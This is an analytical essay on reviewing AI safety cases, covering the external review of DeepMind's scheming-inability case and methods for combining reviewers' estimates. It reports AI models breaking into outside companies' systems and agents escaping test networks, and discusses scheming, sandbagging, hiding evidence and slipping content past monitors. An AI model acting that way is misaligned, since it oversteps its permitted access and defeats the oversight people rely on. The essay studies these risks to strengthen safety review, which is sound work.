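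*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counted training as part of development. Before training starts, a developer can check whether its test networks are sealed, whether its agents can reach one another and how quickly staff would notice a breach, even if nobody can yet describe the model's abilities. It could repeat these checks as the model improves. The summer's incidents exposed failures of these kinds.

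### Judging the earlier verdicts fairly

After an incident, people tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A reviewer who knows about the open network may conclude that any competent person would have checked it, and that the "very low" verdict was careless from the start.

What people wrote beforehand is a better guide. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argued in June that some of Anthropic's verdicts, including "very low" for alignment risk, were more confident than its methods justified. That criticism looks sound now, but it concerned comparisons and evaluations that Anthropic's own findings had put in doubt. It did not predict that Claude would break into real companies.

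METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (March 2026) records METR's reliance on weeks without a major incident. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside company's systems in January, but nobody at Anthropic found out until August. METR's statement is still true, because the break-in happened in a private test. But it relied on somebody noticing when things went wrong, so reviewers can now give the quiet weeks less weight. Without the written statement, METR might honestly have remembered relying on those weeks less than it did.

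The opposite mistake is to explain away each incident separately, for example by blaming one on a badly configured network and another on a software flaw, and dismissing a third because it had no serious consequences. If four independent explanations each have an 80% chance of being correct and complete, there is only a 41% chance that all four are. Anthropic's four break-ins shared a partner and a misconfiguration, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The AISI incident, the October cases and the Hugging Face attack each need their own explanation.

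Listing assumptions in advance protects against both mistakes. Suppose that in March Ruth had written down 40 assumptions behind her verdict on Heron, including that the test networks were sealed, and had given each a 2% chance of failing within the year. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 55%, and the chance of four or more is less than 1%. A single failure would therefore not show that she had been careless, though she would still have to withdraw whatever depended on that assumption. If four had failed by December, even with a good excuse for each, she ought to conclude either that her 2% was too low or that the failures had a common cause, and lower her confidence in the other 36.

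## Reviewing a safety case by trying to defeat it

A list of assumptions protects Ruth only if it includes the ones that fail. If she expects Heron to be harmless, she may never think to list the assumption that the test networks are sealed. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, proposed in her 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World* that reviewers instead try to show that a system is not safe to deploy.

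Leveson argues in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that people look for evidence that confirms whatever goal they have set themselves. Safety-case writers who want to prove a system safe will therefore collect evidence that it is, and she thinks they can always find some, even for a dangerous system. One of her examples is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost in an accident in Afghanistan. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and Safety Cases*, says the Nimrod's safety case was very long and missed obvious risks, and lists "prior assumptions of safety" among the faults of such documents. The official review of the accident recommended calling safety cases "risk cases" instead.

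*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) supports a milder remedy, in which safety case authors examine why their own system may be unsafe. But *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that authors find it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to keep confirmation bias out of their work.

Even Leveson's critics mostly accept her argument about confirmation bias. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson draws on a decade of regulating North Sea oil and gas. Because Leveson gave no source, he disputes her claim in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that some industries with safety cases have had much higher accident rates. But he agrees with her about the bias, and says it is why British and Australian offshore regulators put so much emphasis on challenging safety cases rigorously. In *The Next Accident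 Awaits* (2014), Leveson doubted that review would be enough, because reviewers can have the same bias and can't make up for inadequate methods of analysis. The second problem is serious for frontier AI, where the methods are still immature.

Looking for danger can change a decision, though. Leveson describes an assessment of a new missile defence system in which the assessors, who were not there to argue for the system, looked for ways it could launch by accident. They found so many that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of the scenarios, every component was working as intended, so checking the components one by one would have missed them.

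### DeepMind's argument about scheming

The six outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case adopted Leveson's approach. DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. The argument has two branches:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of what it is and where it is running.
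2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, because it did badly on tests of them.

The model is harmless in this respect if the first branch is right and the model lacks at least one of the two abilities. If the first branch is wrong, the test scores in the second branch may not matter.

DeepMind based its standard for stealth on a comparison with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as the best humans to succeed at sabotage. The second branch relied on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

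### From a first reading to three counter-cases

The review took about four person-months. Between them, the six reviewers knew about system safety, AI governance, machine learning and evaluations, but some had never worked on a safety case. They first studied Assurance 2.0, then each read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down any doubts. Together, these lists contained many of the problems the team later worked out in detail, and the more experienced members had spotted more of them.

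The team next checked the scope and logic. DeepMind's main claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but its paper mostly discussed harm from scheming, and the abstract called the model only "almost certainly incapable". The reviewers also wrote their own description of the system, because DeepMind had not published one. They listed eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and human overseers, but DeepMind had tested only the language model itself. The other components could supply abilities that the model lacks. For example, a model that can't work out how its overseers monitor it could learn this from security documentation that an employee pastes into its prompt.

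They then worked out their own risk pathways, or ways the model could cause severe harm. In one scenario, an AI coding assistant changes the settings of a Google Cloud system, a colleague approves the change, and the system later fails for customers such as airlines and hospitals. The assistant needs only the ability to write code. Stealth and situational awareness would help but aren't necessary, so the outage could happen even if DeepMind's test results were correct.

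In another scenario, a researcher tests an agent in an environment that is supposed to be isolated but has unrestricted internet access, and the agent uses that access to establish itself outside the company. The reviewers also warned that many copies of a model might coordinate, while companies design their oversight for a lone human insider. They published this in April 2026, and both dangers appeared in the attacks that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that July. Checking DeepMind's scores more carefully would not have revealed either danger. The reviewers were writing about Google, though, and a long list of dangers will usually include a few that come true.

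Two reviewers searched for defeaters by each examining every step of one branch and then criticising the other's work. They published a list of 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had left those ten open without estimating the risk from each or explaining why that risk was acceptable.

Two members of the team also weighed the evidence by its likelihood ratio, which they reported in words and not in numbers:

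| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in real use | Weak |
| It doesn't reliably show the situationally aware behaviour the tests measure | Moderate |
| It lacks the situational awareness that would matter in real use | Weak |

The support for the last claim was weak partly because nine of the eleven tests were so similar. In each of the nine, the model could finish its task only if it realised it had to change a configuration file. The reviewers therefore counted the eleven tests as about three distinct ones. Suppose each independent failure doubles the odds that a model lacks situational awareness. Starting from even odds, eleven failures would make this 99.95% likely, but three would make it only 89% likely.

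The reviewers found two of the stealth tests informative. One tested whether the model could hide evidence of its actions, and the other whether it could get forbidden content past a monitor. A third test, if anything, counted against DeepMind's claim, because models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being caught.

Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases. In the first, they argue that DeepMind's tests can't establish that the model lacks these abilities, partly because it may have done badly on purpose (sandbagging). In the second, they argue that DeepMind never showed that human oversight works as well on AI as on employees. It may not, because a model can act faster than people and produce more than they can read. In the third, they argue that testing a model is not enough without evidence about the company that runs it. For example, the company might change the model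 after the tests or relax its oversight under commercial pressure.

In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, a full counter-case argues that the main claim is false, whereas these three argue only that DeepMind had not justified it. If all three are right, Gemini 2.5 Pro may still be incapable of severe harm, just as Kestrel might have been incapable of a takeover even with better tools.

### Can an accident refute a claim about sabotage?

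One premise of DeepMind's first branch was that people under default oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers found no worked examples or formal analysis supporting it, and cited two accidents against it. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and it lost over $460 million. In both cases, a change to a powerful system got past the ordinary checks without any stealth.

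Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, while CrowdStrike's losses exceeded it.

Whether the CrowdStrike accident refutes DeepMind's claim depends on what the claim covers. Taken literally, the premise is false, since people under ordinary oversight did cause severe harm. The reviewers also understood that DeepMind made its headline claim broad on purpose, because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. An accident is therefore a fair counterexample.

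DeepMind's best reply would be to give up the broad claim and defend a narrower one, that deliberate sabotage requires stealth. Unlike an engineer who makes an honest mistake, a scheming model has to find a change that would do great damage, learn what its overseers check and perhaps try several times, and any of these steps could give it away. If each step had a 5% chance of attracting attention, a model that needed 20 steps would escape notice only 36% of the time. Accidents are also a misleading sample, because companies deploy huge numbers of changes and people remember the few that ended in disaster.

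This reply is much weaker when the harm takes only one step. At the same 5% chance of detection, a single harmful change would escape notice 95% of the time. A reviewer sees only the code, and a deliberate fault can look just like an honest one. The model would have to know which fault would do the damage, but that mostly takes programming skill. The CrowdStrike accident removes a reason for believing that only an exceptionally stealthy model could manage this, though it doesn't show that a model could. The accident therefore rebuts DeepMind's broad claim but only undercuts the narrow one.

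DeepMind could test the narrow claim directly by having staff insert harmful changes into a copy of the company's systems and count how many got past its reviewers and monitors. The outside team asked for roughly this kind of evidence on how well oversight works under realistic attack.

### What the review achieved

The independent first reading was probably the most useful step for the time it took, since it was quick and raised many of the points found later. The reviewers used the lists of defeaters and the counter-cases to turn those early doubts into specific arguments that DeepMind could answer.

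The formal weighing was less successful. The two people who did it said it forced them to examine the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs were not directly useful. Any numbers would have been highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main dispute was about whether the tests measured the right thing. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* still recommends trying it if there is time.

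The team also spent a lot of effort on work it would normally expect from the developer, such as describing the system and its hazards. Had it been in closer contact with the developer, it could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents. When the reviewers returned to their first lists at the end, they found doubts they had not pursued. One was that DeepMind treated scheming as something a model either can or can't do, although a model might be able to do it in part.

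Nobody knows how much of this was due to the hostile approach, because no second team reviewed the same case without it. The reviewers were also judging their own process, and one of them, Bloomfield, had helped develop the method they used.

The review also doesn't show whether an attack changes anyone's verdict. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project and could comment on a draft near the end, but the review had only one round. METR's longer exchanges with Anthropic led Anthropic to rewrite parts of its reports and METR to withdraw objections. The DeepMind review shows which problems a small team can find from public documents, but a study of how verdicts change would need at least one reply from the developer.

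### Writing down in advance what would change the verdict

*Probative Blindness* describes a view from accident research that preventing accidents depends on people noticing early when a situation they thought was safe has become unsafe. Reviewers can make that easier by deciding beforehand what they would count as a sign of danger.

The simplest condition is an expiry date. DeepMind meant its case to cover the immediate successors of the models it had tested, for up to four months. With an expiry date, a verdict lapses unless somebody argues for it again, rather than standing until somebody challenges it. Renewal can become a formality, so a developer should have to support it with evidence gathered since the last approval.

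The reviewers wanted DeepMind's safety case to end when the model reached a measurable level of ability, or when the model or its use changed, and not only on a set date. In its safety case, DeepMind said the model lacked situational awareness, planning and an understanding of what other people know. These abilities make a model more useful, so DeepMind had good commercial reasons to develop them, and a model might acquire them in two months or in ten.

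Companies in aviation, rail and nuclear power maintain a safety case throughout a system's life. Proposals for dynamic safety cases would do something similar for AI by linking the argument to measurements that continue after release. The developer first identifies the load-bearing assumptions, those whose failure would bring down the conclusion. It then chooses a trigger for each and makes somebody responsible for watching it. For Heron, Ruth might write:

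| Load-bearing assumption | Trigger for a new review | How she would find out |
|---|---|---|
| Heron can't take over a defended network | One takeover in ten tests | Rerun the tests after every update |
| The test networks are sealed | Any traffic to an outside address | Automatic log of connections |
| Staff notice strange behaviour within a day | They miss a planted fault for longer than that | Monthly drill |
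| The public version has no long-term memory | A product team wants to add it | Sign-off for every new feature |

A lower trigger misses fewer capable models but causes more false alarms. Suppose an incapable model takes control of 5% of practice networks by luck and a capable one takes control of 30%. If Ruth reacts to one takeover in ten tests, she will get false alarms on 40% of incapable models but miss only 3% of capable ones. If she waits for two, she will get false alarms on only 9% of incapable models but miss 15% of capable ones. She could use both levels, with one takeover starting a new review and two ending the rule-out.

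Most triggers give her reason to look again but don't show that Heron is dangerous. If she discovers traffic from a test network to an outside address, she knows the network wasn't sealed, but she must still find out what Heron did with the connection.

Triggers also fail if nobody checks whether they have been met. The earliest of Anthropic's four known break-ins happened in January, but the company found none of them until July, so a rule that any break-in reopens the verdict would have had no effect before then. Developers can also loosen a trigger as a model approaches it, just as they can reword a capability threshold. Publishing the triggers with the original verdict would at least let outsiders see the change.

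### Reviewers who are never satisfied

A reviewer whose job is to attack a safety case can always find another doubt. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, points out that some systems turn out to be acceptably safe even though the arguments for their safety had many flaws. A reviewer who treats a flaw in the argument as proof of danger will therefore often be wrong.

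If a reviewer rejects nearly every safety case, her rejections carry little information. Suppose that half of all cases are adequate, and that she rejects 98% of the inadequate ones and 90% of the adequate ones. Her rejection raises the chance that a case is inadequate only from 50% to 52%. A reviewer who rejects 85% of the inadequate cases and 20% of the adequate ones would raise it to 81%. The first reviewer may still find real faults, but a developer would have to judge each objection on its merits and ignore her overall verdict.

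The objection applies to parts of the DeepMind review. The first counter-case is that systems capable of severe harm typically need a demonstrated failure probability of around one in a billion, which testing from the outside can't establish. It also includes the possibility that a model that fails a test of situational awareness has the ability but chose not to use it. Both points may be right, but DeepMind could not answer either with better scores on tests of this kind. The reviewers named other evidence that would help, such as studies of the model's internal workings and proof that oversight works in practice, but did not say how much of it would be enough.

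Reviewers can reduce this problem by accepting the discipline they ask of developers. Before Ruth tries to defeat a safety case, she can write down what evidence would lead her to accept it, and which doubts she would tolerate if someone had examined them and estimated the risk. If she can't think of any evidence that would satisfy her, she should tell the developer at the start, because several months of further testing would be wasted.

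A developer could also measure how well an attacking team distinguishes sound safety cases from flawed ones. It could give the team two safety cases for ordinary software, one that independent experts consider sound and one in which those experts have planted serious faults, without saying which is which. If the team reports as many critical flaws in the first as in the second, the developer has little reason to change its verdict on a model when the same team rejects the model's safety case.

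## Keeping reviewers' judgements independent and combining them

The six reviewers of DeepMind's safety case formed their first doubts independently of one another, but each had read the company's conclusion before forming a view, so their judgements were not independent of DeepMind's. Forensic scientists, intelligence agencies and forecasters have developed methods for keeping people's judgements independent and combining them, and some of these methods have done much better in tests than others.

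### Evidence first, verdict last

The simplest method is for a reviewer to write down her own estimate before she sees the developer's. In an invented example, Ruth reads the logs of a model's hacking tests and puts the chance that the model can take over a company network at 12%. She then reads the developer's report, which gives a 2% chance, and its reasons lead her to settle on 7%. Her notes show that she lowered her estimate by five points after reading the report, so she can ask which of its arguments justified the change. If she had read the report first, she might have settled on 4% without learning that the logs alone would have led her to a higher estimate.

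Forensic scientists call a stricter version linear sequential unmasking. An examiner comparing a crime-scene fingerprint with a suspect's print studies the crime-scene print and records its features before she sees the suspect's. If she saw both at once, she might find features in a smudged crime-scene print because she had seen them in the suspect's. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI Laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach partly because an official inquiry found that circular reasoning had contributed to the error.

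An expanded version covers any kind of expert evidence. As *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains, experts see only information relevant to their task, and they start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For an AI model, Ruth might begin with the raw transcripts and the test set-up, then look at the scores, then the developer's argument and finally its conclusion, recording an estimate at each stage. Somebody else would have to control the files, and this order is impossible if the developer hands over only a finished report.

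There is good evidence that this bias exists. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Some of those changes might have happened anyway, because examiners are not perfectly consistent. But *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. These findings don't show how much a better order of information would reduce the bias.

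Some forensic scientists object that context makes their decisions more accurate. In response, *Science, evidence, law, and justice* cites an analysis by Bill Thompson, who showed that the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly if irrelevant information leads examiners to declare a match on weaker evidence. This argument is weaker for AI reviews because a developer's verdict is relevant. The developer usually knows things about its model that the reviewer doesn't. So Ruth should see the developer's verdict, but only after she has written down her own.

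### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, returned to the experiment in which students read two studies of the death penalty and preferred the one they agreed with. They told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The instruction to be objective did not reduce the bias, but asking about the opposite result largely removed it.

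Ruth can ask the same question when a model fails a test. If the model had succeeded, would she have accepted the result or complained that the practice network was unrealistic? The question takes a minute and doesn't require her to believe that the model is dangerous. The evidence for this method comes from students with strong political opinions, though, and judging both outcomes by the same standard doesn't guarantee an accurate conclusion. The chatbot experiment by Recchia and colleagues also suggested that reading both sides can make people too wary of a correct answer.

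### A method that failed its trial

Intelligence agencies teach a more elaborate technique called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The analyst draws a table with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. She rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from –2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), and removes evidence that doesn't distinguish between the explanations. Then she adds up only the negative ratings for each explanation and picks the one with the least evidence against it.

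This rule can rank an explanation with almost no support above one with strong support. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example with five pieces of evidence. Four of them strongly support explanation A and one strongly contradicts it, so A scores –2. Explanation B has almost no support and one mild contradiction, so it scores –1 and ranks above A. ACH also has no step for considering how likely each explanation was before the evidence came in.

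Mandel and colleagues tested the technique in a randomised trial with 50 British intelligence analysts. Half were trained in ACH and had to use it, and the other half worked however they liked. Everyone estimated the chances that a captured man belonged to each of four invented tribes, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him, such as his age and the languages he spoke. Bayes' rule gives chances of 46%, 31%, 15% and 8% if the facts are treated as independent.

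The analysts who used ACH missed these figures by 26 percentage points on average, and the others missed by 21. Random answers would have missed by 33. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so the trial did not show that ACH helps or harms.

ACH users were much better at judging which facts were informative, but this did not make their probabilities more accurate. One reason may be that only 3 of the 25 ACH users took the sizes of the tribes into account in their written work, compared with 13 of the 25 untrained analysts (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019, *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*). Most ACH users also ignored the rule about counting only negative ratings, which may have been better than following it.

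The trial was not an entirely fair test of ACH. The analysts were fairly new, with an average of 14 months' experience. The scenario also named all four tribes, so the trial couldn't show whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise have missed. That benefit might be the best reason for safety reviewers to use ACH, because someone who has to fill in a column headed "the model failed on purpose" can't forget the possibility.

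Simple arithmetic helped far more than ACH did. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% with ACH and 154% without it. Mandel and colleagues changed each set of answers by the smallest amount that made it add up to 100%. For example, they would subtract five percentage points from each of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%. This correction cut the average error by 35%, and averaging all 50 analysts' corrected answers brought the total reduction to 61%.

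Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three analysts. Much of it was smoothing, because averaging random answers reduced the error by about as much. But averaging the analysts' answers also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which averaging random answers did not.

### Five estimates and one dissent

An average of reviewers' estimates can only include what they are willing to say. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model, Merlin, can take over a defended network, and will issue a rule-out if its reviewers put the chance below 5%. Five reviewers have studied the tests. The table shows the estimates they would write down privately and the ones they would give if they spoke in turn at a meeting, starting with Ruth.

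| Reviewer | Private estimate | Estimate at the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2% | 2% |
| Tom | 4% | 3% |
| Amir | 4% | 3% |
| Lena | 6% | 4% |
| Nadia | 40% | 8% |
| Average | 11.2% | 4% |

Nadia has noticed that the testers stopped every run after an hour, when Merlin was often still making progress. After hearing four low estimates, she assumes her colleagues know this and don't think it matters, but none of them has noticed. The meeting produces a rule-out that is recorded as nearly unanimous, whereas the private estimates would have shown a disagreement that needed explaining.

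The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is designed to prevent this. Experts read the same briefing and privately give estimates with written reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, including the reasons for outlying answers, and the experts revise their estimates, repeating the process until the estimates settle. Nadia's colleagues would read that somebody had said 40% because of the one-hour limit, and they could check the logs. If she was right, their second estimates might be 15%, 20%, 20%, 25% and 45%, which average 25%. If she had misread the logs, she might lower her estimate to 6%, and the average would be 4.4%. The company could then issue its rule-out on better grounds than it had after the meeting.

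The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi process that allows open discussion. Experts investigate the question, make private estimates, discuss them as a group, and then make second estimates individually. A coordinator combines the second estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses IDEA to estimate how much AI helps attackers. Its models often contain tens of quantities, each needing estimates for five levels of AI ability, so the experts complete both rounds in their own time to avoid fatigue.

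A company also has to decide how to combine the estimates. The median of the five private estimates for Merlin is 4%, which hides Nadia's dissent just as the meeting did. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 6.4%, and the ordinary average is 11.2%. Only the median would allow a rule-out, so the company should choose its method before anyone sees the estimates. It should also publish the range, because a single figure would not show that one of the five reviewers saw a serious problem.

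Delphi has a fairly good record on questions whose answers researchers can check. In a 1999 review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Rowe and Wright counted 12 studies in which Delphi groups did better than an average of separate individuals, two in which they did worse and two in which they tied. Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi did better than other structured methods.

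Reviewers can seldom check an estimate of AI risk against a known answer. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) compares two panels of cybersecurity experts from an earlier study. Both panels estimated the chance that attackers would successfully develop malware with help from AI models of various abilities, and both could revise their estimates in a second round. Their final estimates still differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, and one panel's were consistently lower. Even a careful procedure can therefore give a company a very different estimate depending on which experts it invites.

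Delphi is also slow. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a typical three-round study takes three to four months and that experts may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. A full study of each of Anthropic's risk reports would take up most of the time between reports.

### A panel of language models

In 2025, Barrett and colleagues proposed using language models as the experts. Their panel for judging confidence in safety cases consists of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each assigned a role such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy gives a probability, reads a summary of the others' answers and then answers again. The process stops after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the answers falls below 10 percentage points.

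Barrett and colleagues first tested the panel on 100 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, about events after the model's training data ended. Although the website's human forecasters had more recent news, the panel was better calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened.

The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight concerns about a cyber safety case would prove correct. It gave 71% to the concern that cyber risks might outpace monitoring and 19% to the concern that models might scheme to evade attempts to elicit their abilities. When Barrett and colleagues ran the whole process ten times, the answers to each question had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 percentage points. They argue that this makes the method more reproducible than human judgement and potentially more transparent.

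A reproducible answer can still be wrong every time, like the reading from a bathroom scale that is always five kilos too low. The ten runs show how much the procedure's results vary, so a result of 19%, plus or minus 5, doesn't mean the true probability is probably between 14% and 24%.

The main objection is that copies of one model share their training data and therefore their mistakes. Asking one copy to act as an economist and another as a policy analyst doesn't give them different educations. The effect on an average is easy to calculate. If each panellist's error is typically 10 points and the errors of any two panellists have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of an average of *n* panellists is

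10 × √[(1 + (*n* – 1)ρ) ÷ *n*]

The average of fifty independent panellists' estimates would have a typical error of 1.4 points. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the typical error would be 9.0 points, hardly better than asking one of them. Five people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would do better, at 6.0 points, if each was as accurate as one copy of the model.

Lorenz and Fritz gave five expert roles to each of several models and asked about the risk from ransomware, malicious software that locks files and demands payment. First estimates differed by 2.4 points between roles on the same model and by 4.8 points between models playing the same role. After the panellists read one another's reasoning, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. A panel that uses one model will therefore appear to reach a consensus when its agreement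 comes mostly from sharing that model. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round estimates and the disagreement between models.

Barrett and colleagues give more weight to panellists whose answers vary less between rounds. A panellist whose answers have a standard deviation of 2 points across the rounds gets five times the weight of one with a standard deviation of 10. This is meant to reward stability, but it also penalises a panellist that changes its answer after reading a good argument, even though the purpose of having several rounds is to allow such changes.

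Still, the newer models did well where Lorenz and Fritz could check them. Panels predicted how often an AI agent would succeed on a set of hacking tasks, given the results of other agents. Panels of GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 points on average, whereas guessing the average of the other agents was off by 12 to 20. But most of that skill depended on knowing the agents' names, and without the names of the agents and tests, the predictions were close to noise. This is a problem for a reviewer of an unreleased model, which no panellist has read about. The panellists' plausible ranges were also too narrow, containing the true value only 39–80% of the time.

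The best feature of such a panel for revising correctly is that it can be rerun without its earlier answer. Lorenz and Fritz reran an expert study of sea-level rise with observations published after the original, and GPT-5.1's middle estimates fell by 11–28%. Ruth could run a panel with and without a discredited test and compare the change with her own revision. If the panel's estimate changed by 15 points and hers had changed by two, she would have reason to check her working, even if she trusted neither of the panel's estimates.

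### Two camps spend eight weeks together

Reviewers who disagree can also try adversarial collaboration, in which scientists on opposing sides jointly design decisive tests (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict important events, organised such a collaboration on AI risk in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results.

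The participants were eleven people concerned about AI and eleven sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events, and the other two were experts in the field. The concerned participants were experts suggested by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts, summarised each other's arguments and debated online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

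They also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Most of the answers were due by 2030. The project defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

| Median estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
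| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The two groups' shifts were similar in terms of odds, although the concerned group seems to have moved much further. The sceptics multiplied their odds by 1.2, and the concerned group divided theirs by 1.33. A very weak piece of evidence would justify either change. Some of the movement also had nothing to do with the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to politicians and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

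Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each side could summarise the other's case well. Both expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. They also gave fairly similar chances of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, at 30% and 40%. They disagreed about how soon AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps.

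One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A positive finding would worry the sceptics and a negative one would reassure the concerned group, but Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 points to about 21.5. Each group also said it would learn a lot from seeing its own peers change their minds. That is sensible if the peers have new evidence, but if all the members of a group wait for one another, none of them may change their mind.

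Past accuracy doesn't show whether to believe superforecasters or experts. The two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up to an earlier project with 169 participants.

Eight weeks of debate about the year 2100 did not settle these participants' disagreements. Safety reviewers have an easier task, because many of their disagreements are about a particular model in the next few months. If a developer thinks Merlin's failures show a lack of ability and Nadia thinks the testers stopped too early, they could settle the question by agreeing to rerun the tests for a week and writing down beforehand what each would conclude from every possible result.

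### Choosing a method

| Method | Error it addresses | Time needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own estimate first, or sequential unmasking | The developer's conclusion colours how a reviewer reads the evidence | Little, but someone must control the files | Strong that the bias exists, weaker that the order of information cures it |
| Consider the opposite | Stricter standards for unwelcome results | Minutes | Promising experiments with students |
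| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Overlooked explanations and one-sided weighing | Half a day of training, plus the analysis | A randomised trial found no gain in accuracy |
| Correcting and averaging probabilities | Inconsistent answers and individual error | Minutes | Large gain in the same trial, on one artificial task |
| Delphi and IDEA | Deference to the first or loudest voice | Often months | Fairly good for Delphi on checkable questions, little for AI risk |
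| Language-model panel | Cost, and estimates that nobody can repeat | Little | Good at predicting test scores, unproven for rare harms |
| Adversarial collaboration | Arguing past each other | Eight weeks in the AI project | Exposed the disagreement but barely reduced it |

The quickest methods are also among the better supported by evidence. A team with only a week could have each reviewer record a private estimate before reading the developer's conclusion, share the reasons anonymously, ask for second estimates, and average those. It could save a full Delphi study for the one or two numbers on which the verdict depends. An ACH table might still be useful as a list of explanations to consider, if nobody adds up the scores.

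None of these methods can correct a mistake in evidence that all the reviewers share. If the developer gives all five reviewers logs that leave out the same failed safeguard, their errors will be correlated even if they write down their estimates privately. To reduce that risk, at least one reviewer needs evidence from another source, such as tests her own team has run.

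## How incentives and institutional roles affect revision

A reviewer who wants evidence from another source usually has to ask the developer for it. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their outside reviewers, and that experts have questioned those reviewers' independence for that reason. A reviewer's position can distort her verdict even if everyone involved is honest. It matters who pays her, who controls what she sees, who controls what she publishes, and who suffers if she changes her mind. Each can push her towards reassurance or alarm.

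### Who pays

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its most polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial of an alternative with 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians rechecked a sample of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

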